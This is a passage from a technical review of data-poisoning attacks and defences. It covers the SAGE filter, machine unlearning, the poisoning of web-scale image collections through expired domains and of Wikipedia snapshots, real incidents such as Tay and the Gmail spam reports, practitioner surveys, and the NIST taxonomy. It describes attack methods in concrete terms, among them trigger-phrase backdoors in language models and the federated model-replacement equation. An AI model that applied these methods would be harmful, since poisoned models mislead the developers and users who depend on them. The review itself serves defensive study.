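Many filters compare the training data with a set of examples that the developer has verified as clean. These sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of examples, and a few undetected poisons among them can ruin the defence. SAGE needs far fewer verified examples, but some of them must be confirmed poisons. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the verified set $G$ has 22 images, two clean ones from each class and two poisons.

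Twenty-two images are too few to train a detector, so SAGE trains a network on CIFAR-100 to place images of the same class close together and then leaves it fixed. For each unverified image $i$ it computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ to every verified image $j$ in that network's features, and takes a weighted average:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\lambda s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\lambda s_{ij}}}$$

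Here $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, and $\lambda$, which is learned along with the network, controls how strongly the nearest images dominate the score. An image equally similar to all 22 verified images would score 2/22, or 0.09. SAGE deletes images that score 0.5 or more. Checking 50,000 images takes four minutes.

Across pixel limits of 8, 16 and 22, SAGE removed at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average. Attack success was 0% for feature collision and Bullseye Polytope and at most 5% for gradient matching. Between 35% and 51% of the images SAGE deleted were clean, but these made up less than 1.1% of the training set. It deleted more clean images, roughly 1,500 to 2,200, when the verified clean images were drawn at random instead of evenly from each class.

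It did less well in other tests. On TinyImageNet it found 126 of 250 poisons and cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 30% to 10%, with no loss of accuracy. (EPIC deleted 40% of that data set and left the success rate at 30%.) Against four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, it cut success rates from around 90% or higher to between 13% and 46%.

The two confirmed poisons the method needs are hard to find. *SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons of this kind. At that rate, if 1% of the data were poisoned, they would have to check about 1,400 random images to find two. The method is therefore most useful after an incident, when an investigation has already found a few poisons.

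Nobody has tested SAGE against an attacker who knows about it. The paper concedes that such an attacker could undermine the basis of the method by making the poisons unlike one another, so that a couple of confirmed ones would be little help in identifying the rest. Such poisons might also be weaker, but nobody has tested this either. Vote certificates, by contrast, hold no matter what the attacker knows.

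### Unlearning the poisons afterwards

A developer may discover the poisons only after the model is in use. Retraining without them removes their influence completely, but can be very expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning is meant to get the same result by adjusting the finished model. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, presents unlearning as a way to remove the effects of poisoning and restore the model's usefulness.

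Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight leading unlearning methods under conditions that favour the defender. They poisoned a model, then gave the unlearning method all the poisons and used it to try to make the model forget them. For the targeted attack on image classifiers, they used gradient matching and checked whether the model still gave the attacker's answer on the target. They also tested an availability attack, Gradient Canceling, and a backdoor in language models triggered by a chosen word.

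None of the eight unlearning methods undid all the attacks, even with a fairly large amount of computation. Each method's effectiveness varied with the attack and the task. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that unlearning currently offers little advantage over retraining.

They also devised a test that doesn't depend on an attack succeeding. It adds random noise $\xi_z$ of size $\sigma$ to some training images, too faint to see and harmless to accuracy. After unlearning, the tester takes the clean original of each image, computes the gradient $g_z$ of the model's loss with respect to its pixels, and measures how far it lines up with the noise:

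$$I_z = \frac{\langle g_z, \xi_z \rangle}{\sigma\, \|g_z\|}$$

For a model that was not trained on the noisy images, these values average zero with a standard deviation of one. Training on the images pushes the average above zero, and if it stays there after unlearning, their influence has not been fully removed. This test needs a single training run, whereas earlier ones often required training hundreds of comparison models.

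Developers will rarely know all the poisons. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, even full retraining failed to remove the harm from manipulating 1% of the training data when the developer had identified only 80% of the manipulated examples, because the new model was still trained on the rest. One unlearning method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did better than retraining and removed a BadNets backdoor when the developer knew just 10% of the poisons. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) refined this method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Both results concern triggers, which give all the poisons something in common, so a few of them may reveal the rest of the damage. The poisons in a targeted attack need not share a pattern.

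The amount of poison can affect how well unlearning works, even when every poisoned example is known. *MUBox* (2025), a framework for evaluating unlearning, tested several methods for removing the effect of flipped labels from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. One method could no longer maintain the model's accuracy when the number of flipped labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

*Hard to Forget* (2021) considers an attacker who tries to resist unlearning, unlike those in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests. This attacker is a user who contributes data designed to make deletion slow, then asks the developer to delete them, as privacy law may allow. The attack uses up the developer's computing time and can cancel the saving that made unlearning attractive.

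## Live data sources, recorded incidents and surveys of practitioners

In nearly all the experiments so far, the researchers put the poisons into the training set themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could poison data that other people train on. They studied ten public image collections and the copies of Wikipedia that many language models learn from, and found a way to poison both.

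### Image collections and expired web addresses

A collection of several hundred million pictures is usually too large, or too risky under copyright and privacy law, to distribute as files. The maintainer instead publishes an index of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and developers download the pictures themselves, sometimes years later. By then, an address may no longer lead to the picture the maintainer saw. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying for them, and whoever registers a lapsed name controls what appears there. The new owner can change the picture but not its caption, which stays in the index. This restricts an attacker less than a clean-label attack does, because nobody checks that the new picture matches the old caption.

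At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned pictures, for $60 a year. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 41,000 pictures. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought in seven collections. The last column shows which maintainers publish an exact hash of each picture, a fingerprint that changes whenever the file does.

| Collection | Released | Pictures (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Exact hashes |
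|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Before the study |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | No |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | After the study |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | After the study |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | No |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | After the study |
| RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% | No |

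The share of each of the original ten collections that $1,000 would buy ranges from 0.01% to 0.61% in the paper's table, but from 0.02% to 0.79% in its text. Older collections tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M was released while Carlini and colleagues were writing, and $1,000 would already have bought 0.1% of it that day. Its maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect the images, long enough for some of the first domains to expire.

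Control of these addresses is only useful if people still download the pictures. To find out, Carlini and colleagues registered six expired domains for each collection, answered every request with an error message and logged who asked. They counted a visitor as downloading the collection only if it requested at least 90% of the listed pictures on those domains, including some from all six. They also required at least half of the visitor's requests to be for listed pictures, which screened out ordinary web crawlers. More than 800 downloads passed these tests. (The paper gives the monitoring period as six months in one place and twelve in another.)

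Carlini and colleagues then tested whether such a small share could change a chosen prediction. They replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, kept the original captions and trained an image-text model on the result. The model gave the chosen image the attacker's label 60% of the time, a rough figure because it comes from one trained model and ten classes. A second attack, which aimed to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion block a chosen image, succeeded more than 90% of the time. Both attacks are targeted poisoning in NIST's narrow sense.

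The result depends on the kind of model. Many of the CIFAR-10 experiments poisoned 1% of the training data. The same share of LAION-400M would be about four million pictures, and an attacker could have controlled roughly 200,000 of the dataset's pictures for $1,000.

### Snapshots of Wikipedia

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers undo about half of the bad edits within five minutes. But developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals, not on the live site. A bad edit that is present when an article is copied stays in that snapshot even if someone reverts it a minute later. Wikipedia copied its articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when each one would be copied.

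Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from 18 months of editing records that well-timed malicious edits would have got into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. For Wikipedias in other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They don't expect anyone to reach such shares, because Wikipedia limits rapid editing and blocks offenders. These measures hinder a targeted attacker less, since one may need only a few articles and can try the same ones again at the next snapshot.

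### What the maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues told all the maintainers before publishing. The maintainers of six of the ten collections then began to publish exact hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the program that had sent about three quarters of the requests they logged.

Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hash. A developer who enforces the hash check loses the other 1.8 million, though most had presumably just been resized or saved in another format. Looser fingerprints that tolerate such changes would keep those pictures, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that passes.

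Publishing hashes also achieves nothing if nobody checks them. Two of the face collections already had hashes, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection checked them. Three collections that appeared after the paper's first release, including RefinedWeb, had no hashes. A matching hash proves only that the image is the one the maintainer indexed, so it does not protect against poisoned images that were online before the index existed.

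For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimate would protect 89.5% of them from a single malicious edit. Another option is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors make in that time. A one-day hold would catch about 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute hold. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. Neither measure would stop an attacker whose edits look acceptable to human editors.

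### Tay

These measurements show what an attacker could have done, so evidence of actual attacks has to come from incidents. One of the best-known involves Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and two messaging services in March 2016. Tay picked up language from the people it talked to, and in less than a day was posting racist and misogynist messages. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, lists the case as poisoning. In the ATLAS account, which PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* reproduces, users coordinated to send Tay abusive messages until it produced similar ones.

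Tay could have posted some of the messages without learning anything. CNN (2016) reported that it would repeat whatever a user wrote after telling it to "repeat after me". According to a later account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, Tay also used offensive language unprompted. For example, when someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay linked him to Hitler. This is better evidence of learning, but the reply could still have come from stored phrases rather than retrained parameters. Both accounts describe only what Tay posted, so they don't show what had changed inside the model.

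The users wanted Tay to be offensive in general, not to give a particular false reply to a particular message, so this was not targeted poisoning. It also fits the definition of availability poisoning poorly, because they weren't trying to make Tay incapable of conversation.

### Gmail's spam filter

The evidence of deliberate attacks on training data is much better for Gmail. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), writing from inside Google, says that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Gmail's classifier learns from these reports, so each one acts as a training example with a flipped label. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

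Bursztein calls these incidents attempts and does not report that any succeeded. He also doesn't say how many false reports there were or how much the filter changed, and nobody outside Google can check his account. It is good evidence that attackers try to poison a live system, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

The spammers wanted to shift the boundary between spam and ordinary mail in their favour. If they wanted Gmail to accept only their own kind of message, this was closer to a subpopulation attack, and if they didn't mind how much other spam got through, it was closer to availability poisoning. Neither version involves a single message chosen in advance. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had already demonstrated a more precise attack on a spam filter, which they called a focused attack and which stopped a victim from receiving specific emails. They also made the SpamBayes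 filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages.

Bursztein recommends limiting how much any one user can contribute to the training data, comparing each new classifier with the previous one on the same mail, and testing it on a fixed set of known examples before release. These last two checks should reveal a broad shift of the kind the spammers wanted. They would probably miss a change in how one message is classified, unless that message or a very similar one was included in the checks.

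He also counts as poisoning a 2017 campaign in which users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for the CNN app in app stores. But bad ratings lower an app's average directly, whether or not a model trains on them.

### The VirusTotal ransomware samples

VirusTotal is a service where people upload suspicious files to see how various antivirus products classify them. Security companies also use the uploaded files, so the service is an obvious place to plant poisons. The ATLAS record, dated 2020 and copied by PromptRiskDB, describes how researchers at the security company McAfee noticed and investigated an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. They found that someone had submitted many samples of the family within a short time. All the samples had the same compile time, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. Someone had used a program that rewrites code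 to turn one original file into many variants. Some variants wouldn't run, but antivirus products still classified them as the same ransomware.

There is little evidence of what happened next, which determines whether this was poisoning. An early version of the case study, in Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, states that the variants poisoned the data that models use to recognise this family. Another early version, also on Hack Liberty, names the McAfee researcher who reported the case but gives its source as "None". AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, credits McAfee and classifies the case as poisoning, but its entry is based on the ATLAS case study, so it isn't independent confirmation.

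The observed effect was on the uploaded files. They came from real ransomware, so an existing classifier or signature could have recognised them without any retraining. Demonstrating poisoning would require showing that a model trained on the variants then misjudged other files, and the case study describes no such test. Nobody knows who uploaded the files or why. With no known target or loss of accuracy, the case can't be classified as either targeted or availability poisoning.

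In a survey reported in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), one respondent described a malware classifier that got worse because its training data contained too much of one malware family. A badly configured filter had caused the excess by accident, although it looked like poisoning.

### What practitioners fear and what they have met

Companies worried about poisoning before they had much experience of it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), researchers at Microsoft interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, most of them large and in fields such as security, health care and government. They asked each organisation which one of 11 attacks would hurt it most. Poisoning got 10 votes and model stealing, in which an outsider copies a model by querying it, got 6. Four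 chose a backdoored model. (The votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.)

The question was about harm, not likelihood, and few of the organisations could judge either, since only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning may have come first because Tay was so well known. One financial company mentioned it by name. If so, part of the concern comes from an incident that may not have involved poisoned training data.

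Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented one of their AI systems, and 24 said yes. Only five of them described an attack on machine learning. Six described data breaches, four described other security problems such as stolen computing time, and nine gave too little detail to tell. Of the five attacks on machine learning, three were evasion and two were poisoning. One of the two poisoning reports vaguely described systems retrained to give false outputs. The other said that a partner company's staff, who labelled the training data and feared losing their jobs to automation, had delayed or sabotaged the work. These attackers were insiders who controlled the labels, and they damaged the models in general.

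Two cases among 139 people is 1.4%. According to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025), 26% of respondents to another survey said that their organisation had been a victim of data poisoning. The polling company Censuswide carried out that survey for ISMS.online, which sells a data privacy and compliance platform and has a commercial interest in a high number. Poisoning may have become more common, and the two surveys reached different people. But most of those who said yes in the survey by Grosse and colleagues meant something else or couldn't explain what they meant. The 26% figure could overstate the problem in the same way, because it counts yes answers without describing the incidents.

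*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a later survey of 271 practitioners, conducted in 2023. Of these, 71.6% said outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said the data were public. Among those with inaccessible data, 47.1% used nothing from public sources, but 17.4% got more than half of their data from them. Of all respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned models made by someone else, so poisoned data at another company could affect them too.

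Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume too powerful an attacker. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers covered by an earlier review, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data. Few respondents took that much of their data from public sources. The criticism applies less to the targeted attacks on neural networks described earlier, most of which poisoned 1% or less of the training data.

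Both surveys define poisoning as an attack on overall performance, so the respondents' opinions are mainly about availability poisoning. The 2022 question about incidents was broader and could include targeted attacks, but respondents could report only what they had noticed.

### Why a successful targeted attack might go unreported

Accuracy checks are unlikely to reveal a targeted attack, and a wrong prediction gives the victim little reason to suspect one. A lender who finds that the model approved a bad loan will usually assume it made an ordinary mistake. The lender would have to trace the mistake to particular training examples to learn that it was deliberate, and correctly labelled poisons look ordinary even to someone searching for them.

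The evidence may also be gone. Carlini and colleagues could not get the original LAION-400M images because nobody had saved them. A developer who deleted the images after training a model would have the same problem, since downloading them again could return different images.

Few organisations are prepared to investigate attacks on their machine-learning systems. Of the 25 that gave Kumar and colleagues a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure these systems, and most security engineers could not detect or respond to such an attack. In their 2024 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers clustered around 50, as they would if people were guessing, and the researchers discarded the question.

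How much a lack of reports proves depends on how often victims discover attacks and make them public. Suppose that $k$ targeted attacks have succeeded and that each had a probability $q$ of becoming public. The probability that none has become public is

$$(1-q)^k$$

If $q$ is 1%, there is an 82% chance of hearing about none of 20 successful attacks, so a lack of reports hardly helps distinguish 20 attacks from none. If $q$ is 20%, the chance is about 1%, and a lack of reports would be strong evidence that there had been far fewer than 20 attacks. The surveys give no estimate of $q$. It is probably higher for availability poisoning, because victims notice it more easily.

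A lack of reported attacks doesn't show that attacks are going undetected, because there would also be no reports if nobody had tried. Many attackers may have easier methods. One security analyst told Kumar and colleagues that the main threats were still deceptive emails and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked futuristic.

Searching for traces of poisoning gives better evidence than waiting for reports. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed hands since a collection's release and now served different pictures. Among the CC-3M domains with more than ten pictures, they found one, which belonged to a domain speculator and showed an advertisement. In LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered pictures, and found nothing malicious. The search covered two collections and one method of attack, up to 2022. About 183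 million LAION-400M pictures had changed by then. Without the original files, the researchers had to compare numerical summaries of the pictures, which might miss changes as faint as those in a clean-label attack.

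## Where the NIST taxonomy places these attacks

NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2 E2025, is a voluntary report by Vassilev and colleagues that names and defines attacks on machine learning. They wrote it mainly for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems, and they want machine-learning and cybersecurity specialists to use the same terms for the same attacks. NIST released the report on 24 March 2025 and planned to update it every year. As of 13 November 2026, NIST's page for the taxonomy listed no newer edition, so the 2025 definitions are still current.

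The taxonomy sorts attacks by five properties:

- The type of system. Predictive AI includes classifiers and regressors, while generative AI produces text, images or other content.
- The stage of the life cycle at which the attacker acts, which is usually training or deployment.
- The attacker's goal. An integrity violation forces the system to produce outputs that serve the attacker's objective. An availability breakdown denies users timely and reliable access to the system's service. A privacy compromise leaks information about the model or its data. Generative AI has a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce.
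- The attacker's capabilities, such as control of some of the training data.
- The attacker's knowledge, from white-box to black-box.

NIST classifies targeted poisoning of a classifier or regressor (NISTAML.024) as a training-stage attack on predictive AI. Its goal is an integrity violation (NISTAML.02). The attacker needs control of some training data and may have any level of knowledge. The generative half of the index also lists NISTAML.024, so you can't tell the type of system from the identifier alone. The table compares targeted poisoning with the other kinds of poisoning in the predictive half.

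| Attack | Identifier | Listed under | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | NISTAML.024 | Integrity | Training data |
| Availability poisoning (indexed as "data poisoning") | NISTAML.013 | Availability | Training data |
| Clean-label poisoning | NISTAML.012 | Availability and integrity | Training data, but not labels |
| Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023 | Integrity | Training data and test inputs, or source code |
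| Clean-label backdoor | NISTAML.021 | Integrity | Training data and test inputs, but not labels |
| Model poisoning | NISTAML.011 | Availability | The model's parameters or updates |
| Model poisoning | NISTAML.026 | Integrity | The model's parameters or updates |
| Supply-chain model poisoning | NISTAML.051 | Supply chain | A supplied model or its code |

Parts of the taxonomy are confusing. The index uses "data poisoning" to mean availability poisoning, although targeted and backdoor poisoning also work through data. The report lists "label limit" as a capability, but it is a restriction that means the attacker can't choose the labels. Supply-chain attacks have a top-level group beside the three goals, but a supply chain is a way into a system, and an attacker who uses it may have any of those goals.

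NIST has also acknowledged an error in the index. On 3 June 2025, it added a note to its web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues, saying that the error is on page x, which holds the whole predictive AI index and the start of the generative one. The note doesn't describe the error and refers readers to a list of potential updates. One entry on page x disagrees with the body of the report, though this may not be the error NIST means. The index lists clean-label poisoning under both integrity and availability, but Vassilev and colleagues attach its identifier only to a passage on availability.

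The generative index on the next page has another mismatch. It lists NISTAML.037 as "training data attacks" under privacy, but the body uses that identifier for a paragraph about poisoning generative models. Because of these mismatches, an incident record is clearer if it gives the attack's name beside its identifier.

### Classifying four attacks

Suppose a loan applicant adds copies of their own application, labeled "approve", to the lender's training data. This is a training-time attack on a predictive model, and it is an integrity violation because the applicant wants one answer that benefits them. The applicant controls some training examples and their labels, so NIST classifies the attack as NISTAML.024. It can be black-box because the applicant only needs to know their own application.

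Vassilev and colleagues call this label flipping. They use the same term under availability poisoning, where the attacker mislabels enough examples to damage the whole model. What separates the two attacks is which predictions change. (Their glossary defines label flipping more narrowly, as an attack that can only change labels, which wouldn't cover adding copies.)

An attacker who uses gradient matching to make a model misclassify one aeroplane has the same goal and acts at the same stage, but can't choose the labels. Two identifiers apply: NISTAML.024, because the attack affects a chosen input, and NISTAML.012, because the poisoned examples are correctly labelled. Most of the attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe under targeted poisoning would qualify for both. The gradient-matching attack is white-box or gray-box, depending on how much the attacker knows about the model and its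 training. Here too, the technique alone doesn't determine the category, because other researchers have used gradient alignment to craft clean-label poisons for availability attacks.

The yellow square that Gu and colleagues put on stop signs is a trigger. The attacker has to put it on training images and later on real signs. Because this requires control of both training data and test inputs, the attack is backdoor poisoning, NISTAML.023. If all the poisons had correct labels, it would be NISTAML.021. A company that trains the network for a customer could plant the same backdoor through the source code, and Vassilev and colleagues would still classify it as backdoor poisoning. They also include attacks that build the backdoor into the network's structure. But multiplying some of the network's weights, as Gu and colleagues did to strengthen a backdoor, is model poisoning with an integrity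 goal, NISTAML.026. If the attacker then supplied the network to other developers, the attack would also fit NISTAML.051.

The fourth attack takes place in federated learning, where many participants, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client trains on its own data and sends the resulting change in the parameters to a server. In a simple version, the server averages the changes $\Delta_k$ from $K$ clients and adds the average to the current parameters $w$:

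$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta_k$$

An attacker who controls the last client and wants the shared model to have parameters $w_p$ can set $w_{\text{new}} = w_p$ and solve for the change to send:

$$\Delta_K = K(w_p - w) - \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Delta_k$$

Late in training, the other clients' changes are often small, so the attacker can ignore them and send about $K(w_p - w)$. With 100 clients, that is 100 times the change the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks model replacement or model boosting. They note that even if a server rejects unusually large changes, a determined attacker can design an update that stays within its limits.

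The attacker's capability here is control of the model. The attack is NISTAML.026 if $w_p$ changes a few chosen predictions or responds to a trigger, and NISTAML.011 if it performs badly in general. Vassilev and colleagues write that availability attacks usually require control of a large share of the clients. That presumably applies to servers that filter updates, because under plain averaging one client could use the same equation to install a useless model. They also report that most backdoors planted this way fade unless the attacker's clients keep taking part in training.

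If the client instead poisons its own data and then trains normally, its capability is training data control, and an attack on one chosen input falls under NISTAML.024. The server receives only a list of parameter changes in either case, so it may not be able to tell which attack took place.

### Earlier schemes

Much of the vocabulary is older than NIST's work. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks on learning systems by whether the attacker influences training or only probes a finished model, whether the attack is targeted or indiscriminate, and whether it violates integrity or availability.

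In 2018, Suciu and colleagues replaced the division between white-box and black-box attackers with their four FAIL dimensions, and NIST cites their work for its gray-box category. Their scheme is more detailed than NIST's. For each dimension, they wrote questions for researchers to answer, such as whether the attacker knows a feature's exact values or only that the feature exists. They also considered which features an attacker can alter. For example, a system that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit may take its features from several databases, and an attacker may be unable to change some of them. NIST classifies both this attacker and one who can write whole training examples as having training data control. NIST also has no category for the poison budget, which Suciu and colleagues treat as a separate constraint on the attacker.

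NIST (2019) published a draft taxonomy for comment, then replaced it in March 2023 with the first draft of its current report, by Vassilev and colleagues. Vassilev and colleagues say their poisoning categories were inspired by *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers that divides data poisoning into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks. The survey's definition of targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants the model to misclassify a specific set of clean test samples, is close to NIST's.

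Cinà and colleagues describe the attacker's goal with three properties: whether the attack violates integrity, availability or privacy; whether it targets specific samples or any sample; and whether the attacker wants one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. NIST mostly merges the first two by treating indiscriminate poisoning as an availability attack and targeted poisoning as an integrity attack. The table gives an example of each combination, with NIST's category in brackets.

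| Violation, as Cinà and colleagues define it | Specific samples | Any sample |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity: malicious activity escapes detection while the system otherwise works normally | One malicious program passes as harmless (targeted poisoning) | A detector misses attacks in general (availability poisoning) |
| Availability: legitimate users can't use the system normally | A malware detector blocks one competitor's harmless program (targeted poisoning) | A spam filter rejects ordinary mail (availability poisoning) |

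For the developer of the blocked program, the result is a denial of service. Suciu and colleagues use this case to explain why an attacker who can't alter a competitor's program would choose poisoning over evasion. NIST classifies the attack as an integrity violation because the detector gives the wrong answer that the attacker chose. Both descriptions are reasonable, but Cinà and colleagues treat the harm to the victim separately from the number of inputs affected.

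Two other distinctions in the survey have no counterpart in NIST's identifiers. First, Cinà and colleagues distinguish among models trained from scratch, fine-tuned models, and models trained by an outside company. Bullseye Polytope has the same NIST classification whether the model is fine-tuned or trained from scratch, although it did far better against fine-tuned models in the CIFAR-10 benchmark. Second, they treat knowledge of the test data as separate from knowledge of the model and the training data. They found that some attacks depend on knowledge of the test data, as targeted poisoning does.

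### What changed between the editions

NIST published the previous edition of its taxonomy, labeled "2023", in January 2024. In it, Vassilev and colleagues defined an availability attack as an indiscriminate attack that tries to break down the model's performance, and an integrity attack as one that causes incorrect predictions. The second definition was too broad, because an attack that ruins a model's accuracy also causes incorrect predictions, and only the word "indiscriminate" in the first definition distinguished the two.

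In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues define availability attacks by users' loss of timely and reliable access to the service, and integrity attacks by output that serves the attacker's objective. The new definition of availability suits attacks that slow a system down with queries that take a lot of computation, since the system may still give correct answers. It suits many poisoning attacks less well. After Lu and colleagues' 2022 attack, for example, users of the poisoned ResNet-18 would still get answers on time, and about 89% of those answers would be right. The section on availability poisoning keeps the older idea of an indiscriminate loss of performance that effectively prevents the model's use.

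The new definition of integrity also covers more than was probably intended. It includes attacks whose objective is a model that makes many mistakes, because those mistakes serve the attacker's objective. Classifying such an attack as an availability breakdown therefore depends on the examples in the text as well as the two definitions.

NIST's 2023 and 2025 editions both define targeted poisoning as a change in the model's prediction on a small number of targeted samples. The 2025 edition improves on the 2023 glossary's definition of a backdoor pattern, which required misclassification and so excluded regressors and most generative models. The pattern can now trigger any behaviour the attacker specifies, so the term covers the gaze-estimation and forecasting backdoors described earlier.

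The index and the identifiers are new in the 2025 edition, which also renames the generative AI attack goal "abuse" to "misuse" and adds a section on real-world poisoning. Cisco, which employs two of the co-authors, calls the index a major update that makes the taxonomy easier to navigate.

Vassilev and colleagues also left two earlier remarks out of the 2025 edition. In the 2023 edition, they cited a Microsoft report as showing that poisoning is considered the most critical vulnerability of machine-learning systems in use. The source appears to be the interviews by Kumar and colleagues, in which poisoning got ten votes. That is weak support for such a broad claim, so removing it was an improvement. They had also warned that differential privacy protects less as the number of poisons grows. This is correct, as the bound $e^{b\epsilon}$ shows, and without the warning, readers of the 2025 edition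 may expect too much from the defence.

### Attacks that fit the categories badly

The 2025 edition gives two accounts of how many inputs a backdoor affects. In the introduction to poisoning, Vassilev and colleagues write that targeted and backdoor attacks cause integrity violations on "a small set of target samples". In the section on model poisoning, they describe backdoors that make a model misclassify all samples with the trigger. The second account is the accurate one, because an attacker can make as many triggered inputs as they like, even if such inputs are rare among everything the model receives. A victim who corrected only a few known predictions would therefore leave the backdoor in place.

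NIST discusses subpopulation attacks in its section on targeted poisoning but gives them no identifier. Vassilev and colleagues contrast them with attacks on a few targeted samples, since a subpopulation attack extends to every member of a group. The glossary defines targeted poisoning as affecting a small number of samples, so an attack on a group that makes up a tenth of a model's users falls outside the definition. NIST's figure shows the attackers' goals as separate circles, with no obvious place for attacks that lie between targeted and availability poisoning.

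The report's discussion of generative AI does not clearly separate targeted poisoning from backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a targeted poisoning attack that makes a language model produce bad summaries whenever a query contains a trigger word or phrase. This is a backdoor by their own glossary's definition, because the model performs the attacker's chosen behaviour on any input that contains the pattern.

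If the trigger is a politician's name, the attack may need to be classified differently, because ordinary users type the name when they ask about that person and the attacker doesn't have to alter any query after training. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish backdoor attacks by the need to control test inputs, which this attack lacks. But it affects every query that mentions the politician, so it isn't an attack on a few chosen inputs either. It most resembles a subpopulation attack on a group of queries that share a word. Researchers could avoid the ambiguity by stating who puts the word into the query.

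A trigger can also serve other goals. Souly and colleagues trained language models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase, which denies service to anyone whose text contains the phrase. The generative index lists backdoor poisoning under integrity and privacy but not under availability. It also doesn't list backdoor poisoning under misuse, although Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning a model so that it ignores its safety restrictions whenever a user enters a trigger phrase.

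The case of a detector that misses attacks in general comes from industrial control systems, such as those that run power stations and water treatment plants. Some of these systems use machine learning to detect attacks from sensor readings. Operators retrain the detector on recent data because normal readings drift as equipment ages or conditions change. During retraining, an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors, so the detector learns to treat them as normal and later misses a real attack.

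Vassilev and colleagues include this attack under availability poisoning, but it fits Cinà and colleagues' definition of an integrity violation, because malicious activity escapes detection while the system otherwise works normally. The plant keeps running, the detector still responds on time, and its handling of ordinary readings need not change, though one could argue that a detector that misses attacks is no longer usable. The attack also fits NIST's definition of integrity, because the detector gives the answer the attacker wants. The classification matters because accuracy checks usually reveal availability attacks, but accuracy on routine readings wouldn't reveal this one.

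NIST's discussion of poisoning mentions regression only under availability, with attacks that maximise the mean squared error. But its definition of targeted poisoning requires a changed prediction, which can be a number as well as a class, so poisoning a valuation model to overprice one house by 10% should also be classified as NISTAML.024. NIST probably leaves out targeted attacks on regression because the main regression experiments also measure general damage.

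### The case for the scheme

Despite these problems, most of the attacks described earlier have an obvious place in the taxonomy. For the rest, the five properties usually show where the disagreement lies. Vassilev and colleagues say their definitions are a starting point and aren't exhaustive. No short list of categories could separate every combination of goal, capability and knowledge. Adding the distinctions that Suciu and colleagues draw would make the taxonomy more precise but harder to use.

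The taxonomy's most useful feature is that it links each attack to what the attacker controls, which suggests where a defender can intervene. In targeted poisoning, the attacker doesn't alter the input, so inspecting inputs at deployment won't reveal a trigger, and the developer has to protect or check the training data. With a backdoor, the developer can also detect the attack when the trigger appears in an input. Checking the server's own data won't catch a malicious federated update, so the developer has to examine what the clients send.

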